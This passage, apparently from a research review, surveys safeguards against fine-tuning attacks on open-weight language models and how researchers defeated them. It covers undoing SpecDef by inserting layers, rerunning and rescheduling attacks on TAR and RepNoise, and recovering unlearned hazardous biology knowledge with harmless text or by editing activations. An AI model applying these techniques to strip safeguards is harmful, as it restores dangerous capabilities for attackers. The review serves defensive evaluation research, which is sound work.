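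k ≥ L²‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε² (gradient descent, until the slope is at most ε)

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε) − 1 (Nesterov's method, until the loss is within ε of its minimum)

Here ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖ is the distance from the released weights to the solution. Nesterov's method refines gradient descent and has the best possible rate among methods that use only the slope of the loss. The second result assumes a bowl-shaped loss. Other things equal, raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the first number by 100 million but the second by only about 100.

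A developer could try to increase the distance instead of the curvature, L, or to release the model at a local minimum of the loss that training cannot escape. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think neither is promising, which leaves increasing the curvature as the remaining option. Pretrained models start close to good solutions for many tasks. Bad local minima are rare and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training.

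The argument from curvature doesn't show that an attack must take many steps. Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough for the attacker to succeed, but fewer may be enough. The formulas come from upper limits on the slope or loss after k steps, and the actual slope or loss can be lower. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection to earlier work on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the valley example with c = 1,000, suppose training starts at x = 1 and y = 0.01. The loss is about 500, and a single step reduces it to about 0.00005. One step is enough because training started almost directly above the lowest point, even though the valley is as narrow as before.

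The same paper also proves lower limits on the loss, assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped with positive curvature in every direction. If the slopes along the attacker's path are large, these limits are too weak to rule out fast progress, however uneven the curvature. BECON, the defence proposed in the paper, is therefore designed to make the harmful loss flat around the released weights as well as unevenly curved. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues are sceptical of simply flattening the landscape, because an attacker can take larger steps on flat ground. Higher learning rates did weaken BECON, which fits this concern.

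Their own method, SpecDef, raises curvature directly. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that the greatest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a suitable weight matrix times factors that depend on the rest of the network. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a number α, then inserts layers that cancel the stretch, so the model's outputs stay essentially the same. This takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model.

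The SpecDef defence was tested on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. With α = 10,000, every attempt to retrain the model on WMDP-Bio broke it, at all five learning rates. Optimisers that take curvature into account did not get around the defence either. Muon, the most successful of them, broke the model in every run once α reached 100,000. Smaller values of α may speed up the attack, because they make the gradients larger without making training unstable.

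SpecDef has a serious drawback even where it works, which is that it blocks harmless training along with the harmful kind.

### How an informed attacker restores fast training

An attacker who recognises SpecDef can also reverse it easily by combining each stretched layer with the layer that cancels it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues accept this and don't try to hide the change, because they have a more general result that applies to concealed versions too.

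The result shows that a developer can raise curvature without limit, while leaving the outputs unchanged, only through the weight matrices. This assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the other components, such as the activation functions between layers, do not amplify signals much and have similarly well-behaved derivatives. It also shows that an attacker can add layers to undo the change. If the model has n layers and the largest singular value in any of them is M, the attacker can reduce the largest to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n layers.

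Stretching by a factor of 1,000,000 is the same as stretching by 1,000 twice or by 100 three times. An attacker can therefore spread the developer's multiplier over k layers, with k large enough that no layer's stretch prevents training. The model's size grows in proportion to k, but the developer has to raise the multiplier much faster to force the attacker to add layers. If training tolerates a stretch of 100 per layer, a multiplier of a million requires k = 3, and a multiplier of a trillion requires only k = 6.

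Rosati, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on Llama-3.1-8B with one altered layer. When α was 100,000, one additional layer was enough to restore training, and the model then passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after 130 steps. When α was a billion, three additional layers were enough, and the model passed 60% after 30 steps. The model without SpecDef took 80 steps. The researchers also altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a much smaller model. At the strongest setting, α = 10 million, restoring fast training increased the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds and memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, an amount of graphics memory that many gaming computers have.

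These costs would be higher for a large model, but a professional team could probably manage them. The bigger obstacle is knowing how to carry out the attack, and one person who knows can publish the restored model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that convergence-rate control cannot secure a model against motivated attackers, though it may help keep people from removing safeguards by accident. Their analysis doesn't cover attackers who train a replacement model, either from scratch or on the protected model's outputs.

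They also state the conclusion more broadly, as a limit on any method that maximises the training time for unsafe tasks. The proof doesn't seem to support the broader claim. It covers models that train slowly because of how their weights are arranged. A model might also train slowly because it has many facts to learn, and adding layers does not supply those facts.

### What a useful guarantee would need

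Filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks down, because either could leave the model with a higher starting loss, less useful internal features, or weights that are harder to train. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem limits what information removal can certify on its own, not whether it is useful. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that filtering often takes much more fine-tuning compute to undo than safeguards added after pretraining, although its own tests on protein models found that filtering was not necessarily durable. These findings come from particular attacks, and a better attack could change them.

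A proof that a model is resistant would have to put an upper limit on how much progress an attacker can make at each step of every allowed attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues instead derive conditions under which gradient descent is certain to succeed within a calculable number of steps. Turning their result into a proof of resistance is difficult because a model's response to training changes as it trains. A measurement taken at release may no longer describe the model a hundred steps later, so the proof would also need limits on the step size and on how the response can change.

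In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues published *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, an attempt to get a positive guarantee. "Distribution-specific" refers to raising curvature for particular kinds of data, which could avoid SpecDef's problem of also blocking harmless training. According to Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, the guarantees in this line of work concern training speed under specified assumptions about the attack. A developer who relied on such a guarantee would still have to explain why a real attacker would keep to those assumptions.

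## Experiments on refusals trained to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning quickly undoes ordinary refusal training. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, showed this with Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, then used a classifier to score how harmful its answers to test questions were, from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. When they first trained the model to refuse 10,000 harmful questions, the score still rose to about 0.75.

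Researchers have therefore looked for training that changes how a model responds to fine-tuning, not only how it answers questions. Some methods aim to keep the model refusing after an attack. Others let the attacker remove the refusals but aim to make the attack ruin the model's general ability.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It applies the idea that Henderson and colleagues tried on BERT-tiny to a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeats these steps:

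1. Copy the current weights, θ, and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The result is θ′.
2. Measure how well the safeguard still works in θ′, and calculate which small changes to θ′ would make it work better.
3. Make those changes to θ instead, along with changes that preserve the model's performance on harmless text.
4. Discard the copy and simulate another attack on the new θ.

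For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 100 times. In symbols, the training minimises

λ₁ × (average of L_safeguard(θ′) over simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_harmless(θ)

where the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. L_safeguard is low when the attacked model still refuses. L_harmless is low when the released model predicts harmless text well and processes it with much the same internal activations as before.

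The third step uses an approximation because a change to θ would alter all 64 steps of the simulated attack, and tracing those effects exactly would take too much computing. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, so that moving θ moves θ′ by the same amount. Suppose a model had a single weight, which the attack moved from 2.0 to 0.5. If the safeguard would have worked better at 0.6, TAR nudges the released weight from 2.0 towards 2.1 and then simulates a new attack from there.

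The choice of L_safeguard also matters. Henderson and colleagues trained their model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss rose sharply during the first few steps and then fell, so the attack recovered. For refusals, they used a loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer. For a second version of TAR, which suppresses hazardous knowledge instead of training refusals, they used a loss that favours predictions spread evenly over many possible tokens. This version eventually resisted the attack throughout the 64 simulated steps.

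The first results for refusals were modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, TAR had reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3.

The knowledge version did much better. Its average score on WMDP-Bio after 26 different attacks was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. Most attacks left it near the 25% expected from guessing, but four brought it to 60% or more. The defense again did substantial damage to the model's other abilities, lowering accuracy on general knowledge outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%.

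In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps. They reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they wrote hundreds of steps instead, and their attacks use 500 by default.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

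Rosati, Wehner and colleagues took a different approach, called RepNoise, which does not simulate an attack. It minimises

L_harmless − β × L_harmful + α × L_noise

where α and β are constants. The first term preserves the model's performance on harmless text. Subtracting the second makes harmful answers less likely. The third compares the model's activations on harmful text with random noise, layer by layer, and is smallest when the two are hard to tell apart.

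Without the noise term, training mostly changed the last few layers of the model. The earlier layers still processed harmful text in an orderly way, so an attacker could recover the harmful answers quickly. The researchers tested whether depth mattered by holding some layers fixed during RepNoise training. The defence failed completely with the first ten layers fixed, and the attacked model scored about 0.73 for harmfulness, but it worked almost as well as before with layers 20 to 31 fixed.

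RepNoise looked very strong at first. In six attacks, using 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, the defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, while the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74. The defence also worked against categories of harm left out of the defence training, such as violence, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues reported that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise. RepNoise could also fail when the attacker's examples came from a different collection of harmful questions than the developer's. That is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because the developer has to guess what data the attacker will choose.

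### Defences meant to ruin an attacked model

A refusal that disappears under fine-tuning might still be useful if the model's general ability disappeared with it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe three defences with this aim, which they call self-destruction. (Despite its title, *Self-Destructing Models* is not one of them.)

CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the resulting model to respond to ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The released model works normally, but harmful fine-tuning should move it towards producing only errors.

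SEAM sets the two kinds of learning against each other. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_c the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes by approximately

−η × (g_h · g_c)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses point in opposing directions. Their dot product is then negative, so each training step towards harmful answers raises the harmless loss and makes the model worse at everything else.

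In SDD, the developer trains the model to answer harmful questions with fluent text about something unrelated. This requires no simulated attacks or gradients. For example, the beekeeping model might answer a question about mites in a hive by describing the history of the piano. An attacker has to undo this training to get real answers, and the developer hopes that undoing it will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

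All three depend on a link that training created between harmful and harmless behaviour, and more training might break that link. An attacker could also mix harmless examples into the training data to restore the model's general ability while removing the safeguard.

### Small changes to the original attacks

Because the RepNoise and TAR models were public, other researchers could attack them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests, then made small changes to see which ones affected the results. It tested only the knowledge version of TAR, since TAR's reported benefit for refusals was marginal.

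The RepNoise test code had presented the attacker's examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack gave an identical result. To test the effect of chance, Qi and colleagues first shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model did.

For TAR, they ran three of the original attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the reruns, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, compared with 71% for the undefended model. The reruns used 1,000 steps, twice the default in the published TAR paper but well within the 5,000 in the paper's earlier version.

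An attacker only has to succeed once and can discard the failures. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of working, the attacker needs five attempts on average, so the safeguard increases the computation required only about fivefold.

The attack's success also depended on the training software. When Qi and colleagues replaced the RepNoise test code with a standard Hugging Face training program, the defended model became as harmful as the undefended one, and did so more consistently. The original code included padding, the filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long, when it measured the model's errors, so some of the attack's training went into predicting filler. About three-quarters of the RepNoise test questions also appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack, which made the test a poor measure of how well the defence generalised.

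TAR was sensitive to how the attack started. In some of the original attacks, the first few steps produced enormous gradients, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. When Qi and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule to make the start gentler, the attack recovered most of the lost score every time, with no noticeable increase in computation. Like the curvature defences, TAR thus seems to depend partly on unstable training, and an attacker can remove the instability without knowing much about the defence.

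Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that attacks with LoRA largely broke TAR. But only two of the 28 attacks in the earlier version of their paper used LoRA, while 20 of the biology attacks were variations of fine-tuning on a single dataset. The average over all 28 therefore made TAR look more secure than it was against an attacker who could choose the method. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more for security than the average, which is surely right when one successful attacker can share the model.

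The attacker did not need harmful data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text that the defence was not meant to affect largely restored its WMDP-Bio score, which suggests that much of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. Even before any attack, the updated TAR model solved only 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 74.4%, because it often produced nonsense. Its score on programming problems fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. It also complied with harmful requests in general more often, with its compliance rate rising from 22.2% to 32.2% on one test and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. The training that protected the biology safeguard had apparently weakened the refusals Meta had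 built in.

Qi and colleagues note that such defences may still raise costs for some attackers or protect users who weaken a model by accident, and they ask developers to state which of these benefits they are claiming.

### Longer attacks

A developer could fix the problems with random order, software and settings by testing more carefully, but an attacker who keeps training is harder to deal with. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares BECON with TAR and RepNoise on Llama-2-7B, under attacks of up to 100 passes through a set of harmful instructions. The figures are the percentage of answers that a classifier marked as harmful.

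| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 75 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON appears to be the best defence by a wide margin after ten passes, but RepNoise appears best after 20. After 100 passes, the three defences are within about three percentage points of one another, so the choice between them hardly matters to an attacker willing to train for that long. The comparison has no undefended control, so it does not show whether any of the defences still made a difference after 100 passes.

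Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training more systematically. They first reviewed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and found the training objectives fit four templates. Every template starts from L_align, an ordinary loss that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well.

| Template | Training objective | Defences | What the protection covers |
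|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | largest L_align(θ + δ) over small changes δ, plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Changes no larger than those in training |
| Information removal | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ) | RepNoise, KT-IPA | The representations that existed at release |
| Look-ahead | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | Attacks like the short simulated one |
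| Coupling trap | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD | The trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour |

Here L_h is the loss on harmful answers, L_c is the loss on harmless tasks, and θ′ is again the model after a simulated attack. R is a penalty the developer chooses, such as the noise term in RepNoise or the safeguard loss in TAR. MLAC is the method from *Self-Destructing Models*, KT-IPA combines two templates, and LoX achieves a result similar to the other methods in its row by adjusting the weights without further training.

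The templates suggest a common weakness. The developer prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or 64 steps of training, but an attacker can exceed that limit after release. Zloczower and colleagues predicted that each defence would weaken as the attacker trained past its limit. The argument is plausible but not a proof, since a defence might hold well beyond the attack it was built for.

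They tested the prediction on six of the defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr) and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They also attacked the four undefended models the same way.

The researchers deliberately chose an ordinary attack, using LoRA to train each model on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, and did not adapt it to the model's defence. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each run, they measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data. An automated judge scored each answer to those requests from 0 to 1 according to how useful it was for the harmful purpose. They then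 plotted how both measures changed over each run as training continued.

All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as the undefended model needed, so the defences often failed even to delay the rise for long.

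A rise in harmfulness alone is weak evidence against a defence, because the undefended model may have become far more harmful. Comparing the two is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, and the undefended model scored 0.528, so none of the defences made a meaningful difference in that setting.

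The attack did not always reduce the model's general ability. For Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and the general ability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was much less capable even before the attack, scoring 0.425 for general ability compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and it fell to 0.378 under the strongest attack. Some of the apparent resistance may reflect this loss of ability, since the judge gives low marks to answers that are of little use. Few developers would accept such a loss in a model they wanted people to adopt.

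In other runs the attack succeeded but also damaged the model's general ability. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness reached 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. CTRAP is meant to cause this kind of damage, but it was less successful on Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss an attacker would probably accept.

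The experiment has several limits. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of model, defence and learning rate only once, with one set of harmful examples. They left out nine of the fifteen defences, including TAR, RepNoise and SEAM, so the experiment doesn't test the information-removal template. They also had to adapt SAM-unlearning to refusal, because its developers had designed it to remove knowledge of biology. For four of the defences, they chose settings partly with the same questions they later used to measure general ability.

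The experiment may understate what an attacker could achieve, because someone attacking a real model could repeat failed runs, adjust the method to the defence, or add harmless data to limit the damage. The results are therefore better evidence that the failed defences are weak than that VAA on Zephyr is strong. Even three passes is a short attack, and Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that a longer one might have broken VAA too. The experiment also does not establish the least training that an attack needs, because the early measurements come from runs whose learning rate was still warming up.

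The evidence on whether these refusals reduce access to dangerous capabilities is fairly discouraging. The defences tested so far can make a particular attack fail, and some slow it down, but an attacker can usually defeat them by trying again, changing a setting or training for longer. All of these take far fewer resources than training a replacement model. A better refusal defence may appear, but a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to show that it withstands the attacks that defeated earlier ones.

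### What "resistance" covers

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some models hardened against fine-tuning still fail without any change to their weights. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore doesn't imply resistance to easier attacks.

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to the certification of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows from the rating what the test involved and can judge whether a burglar might bring better tools or stay longer. A claim that a model resists tampering likewise needs to specify which kinds of attack the developer tried, with what data, for how many steps and over how many attempts, and how useful the model remained afterwards. For example, a claim that a model resists 500 steps of fine-tuning covers only attacks of that kind and length.

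## Experiments on whether knowledge is removed or only hidden

A developer could remove the knowledge that an attacker wants instead of trying to make refusals hard to train away. If the beekeeping model contained no knowledge about bees, an attacker would gain very little by training it to stop refusing. The attacker would have to train it on the missing facts, which a novice doesn't have.

Refusals and low quiz scores don't show that knowledge is gone, because the model may still hold facts it doesn't express. If the knowledge is gone, restoring it should require supplying the missing facts, and should take about as much effort as teaching them to a model that never had them. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison as its standard. After the same fine-tuning, an unlearned model should score no higher on the forgotten material than a model retrained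 from scratch without it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for a single fact. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the other year been correct. In symbols,

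I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. It is also impractical to check directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test that approximates it.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another.
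2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Apply unlearning to both groups.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, then quiz it on V.

For example, an attacker might train the beekeeping model on the lifespan of a queen, then ask it what year a particular hive was patented. Nothing in the training text supplies the year. If the model now answers correctly more often than chance, the year was already in the weights, and training on T only undid whatever kept the model from using it.

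Many other tests fine-tune the model on the forgotten text itself. *BLADE* (2026) proposes a method that gets nearly perfect forgetting scores on biographies of invented authors, but reports that the method does worse under such an attack. Because the attack trains on the biographies the model was supposed to forget, the result doesn't show how much the model relearned and how much it had never lost. Counting the fine-tuning steps to recovery doesn't settle this either. Deeb and Roger point out that no particular number of steps separates removed knowledge from hidden knowledge, and that a defence that slows fine-tuning could make hidden knowledge look removed.

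They ran their test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed WMDP questions that might overlap, which left 785 of 3,260. In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts and the test used 157 others. The three unlearning methods were RMU, which Li and colleagues had published with WMDP; gradient difference, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at predicting the rest; and training on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions.

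The main measure was

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material to be kept to 25%.

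A fourth set consisted of made-up birthdays of made-up people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. A control model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Guessing scores 25% and the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so learning some birthdays gave little or no help with the others. No such control was available for the real facts, so their independence depends on how carefully Deeb and Roger chose the questions.

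Unlearning worked much better on the birthdays. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so retraining recovered little of the knowledge with those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them make unlearning look more reliable than it is for hazardous knowledge, which models acquire in pretraining. The birthday result also depended on the dataset, since retraining did recover the birthdays in an earlier version where some names appeared twice with different dates.

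To check whether the test detects hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger hid some on purpose. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it scored 98%, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The score dropped to 35%, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83%. The test also recovered knowledge from a model defended with RepNoise. It could still miss facts hidden one by one in different parts of a model, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

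### Recovery from harmless text

At about the same time, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) brought knowledge back with even less relevant text in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a common form of safety training, which they used to make the model refuse questions on the same subjects. They counted whichever answer option the model gave the highest probability, so that a refusal alone wouldn't lower the score. The unprotected model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio.

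| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio before attack | After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | After changing activations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from material that the developer wanted the model to keep, and contained none of the knowledge in the test. The last column is even harder to explain as relearning, since the attack suppressed certain patterns in the model's activations and left the weights alone. The researchers found these patterns by comparing the unlearned model with the original. An attacker who had the original would have no need of the unlearned one, but the comparison is a perfectly good way to find out what the weights contain. (They also developed a version that works without it.)

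RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training, even though it was designed to remove knowledge. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it somewhat reduced the model's general knowledge. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as safety training does.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on public text could restore unlearned knowledge. They collected public articles on the general topics of 15 WMDP questions and checked that the resulting training text answered none of the test questions. They then asked the model 70 questions without the answer options and used another language model to grade the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, between 1.0 and 1.7 after unlearning by three different methods, and between 5.1 and 5.2 after training on the public text. They had used LoRA for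 the unlearning, which they found easier to reverse, but the score also rose from 1.3 to 6.2 when the unlearning had updated all the model's weights.

A small experiment with names suggests how this can happen. Hu, Fu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, and then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and didn't include "Mark". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Mark" again in every test after 17 steps, but when they had contained it once, it never did. Unlearning seems to have made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so training the model on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

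In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) question whether the harmless text needs to be on a related topic. They made a model forget ten invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names. Training on other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, did little. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors worked much better. In one case it needed only a few updates, while training on the other facts recovered nothing. Similar sentences mattered more than a shared subject. An earlier benchmark had found the opposite, but it had used more training steps for the more relevant datasets. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference disappeared, and in a test on Harry Potter even meaningless placeholder text did about as well as text about the characters.

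Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the unwanted material into many sentence forms before unlearning it. In their tests, training on harmless text then recovered much less of the material. But their main experiments used invented authors, so Deeb and Roger's warning about facts added by fine-tuning applies to those results.

A recovered multiple-choice score can exaggerate how much help the model gives. Hu, Fu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but couldn't get it to complete sentences properly. Łucki and colleagues found that specially constructed prompts restored much of an RMU model's score, but its replies in conversation were often wrong and overconfident. These results still show that the knowledge was in the weights, but an attacker might need further work to extract it in a usable form.

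### Sixteen steps, and what they reveal about prompts

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the broadest of these comparisons. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved the model at eight stages of training under each method, and added a published TAR model, for 65 models in all. They ran five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights against each model. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

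The figures below are for some of the methods, each in its best version. MT-Bench, the conversation test, is scored from 0 to 1 here.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
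| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Every method that left the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted attack, but its model could barely hold a conversation. The attackers trained on biology papers, some of which had also been used for unlearning, so this experiment separates relearning from uncovering hidden knowledge less clearly than Deeb and Roger's does. Still, it seems unlikely that a model could learn that much biology in one step.

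Comparing fine-tuning attacks with prompts is useful even to developers who keep their weights private, because failed prompts don't rule out a better one. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also tried its own prompt attack, kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If a short fine-tuning attack recovers little, prompts will probably recover little too. Fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but the secret attack did better on five models, and all 65 came from one original.

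### Newer unlearning methods

Tests in 2026 have mostly confirmed the earlier findings. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining on Llama-3.1-8B restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on biology and cybersecurity after RMU, and 30 after a newer variant. For most of the methods they tested, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues brought accuracy on WMDP-Bio back to about 60% within tens of training steps at ordinary learning rates. *TRIAGE* also warns against treating a small recovery as success.

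Some models recovered little because unlearning had hardly changed them, and others because it had damaged them so badly that they could no longer do most tasks.

A model's internal activations can also contain knowledge that the model doesn't express. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders to read these activations after three unlearning methods, including NPO. The models no longer gave the answers, but the decoders could still recover them.

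*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Attackers received part of the forgotten material, as in Deeb and Roger's work, but recovered little else. This would be expected if the knowledge were gone, but a method that hid each fact separately could also produce it.

### Moving the weights further

Researchers still don't understand well why unlearning is so easy to reverse, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). One explanation is that unlearning barely moves the weights, so a little training moves them back. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this idea on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for a proper comparison.

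In one experiment, researchers made a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A classifier retrained without those pictures labelled just under half of them correctly, and further training on the remaining pictures made almost no difference. Several unlearned classifiers also labelled around 50% correctly at first, but the same further training raised that to nearly 100%, even though it included none of the forgotten pictures.

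The methods that resisted best had moved the weights furthest from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried increasing the distance directly. One method adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the pictures to be kept. Another minimises

L_retain(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖

where L_retain is the loss on the pictures to be kept, θ₀ the original weights and λ a constant. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods, while TAR added no resistance in this setting. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

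How far the weights move is a less reliable guide for language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that distance can't distinguish a change aimed at the unwanted knowledge from random damage, and gets better predictions by checking whether the change falls mainly on weights that matter for the unwanted material. The rescalings that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used are an extreme case, because they can move the weights a long way without changing any output.

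### Teaching a fresh model

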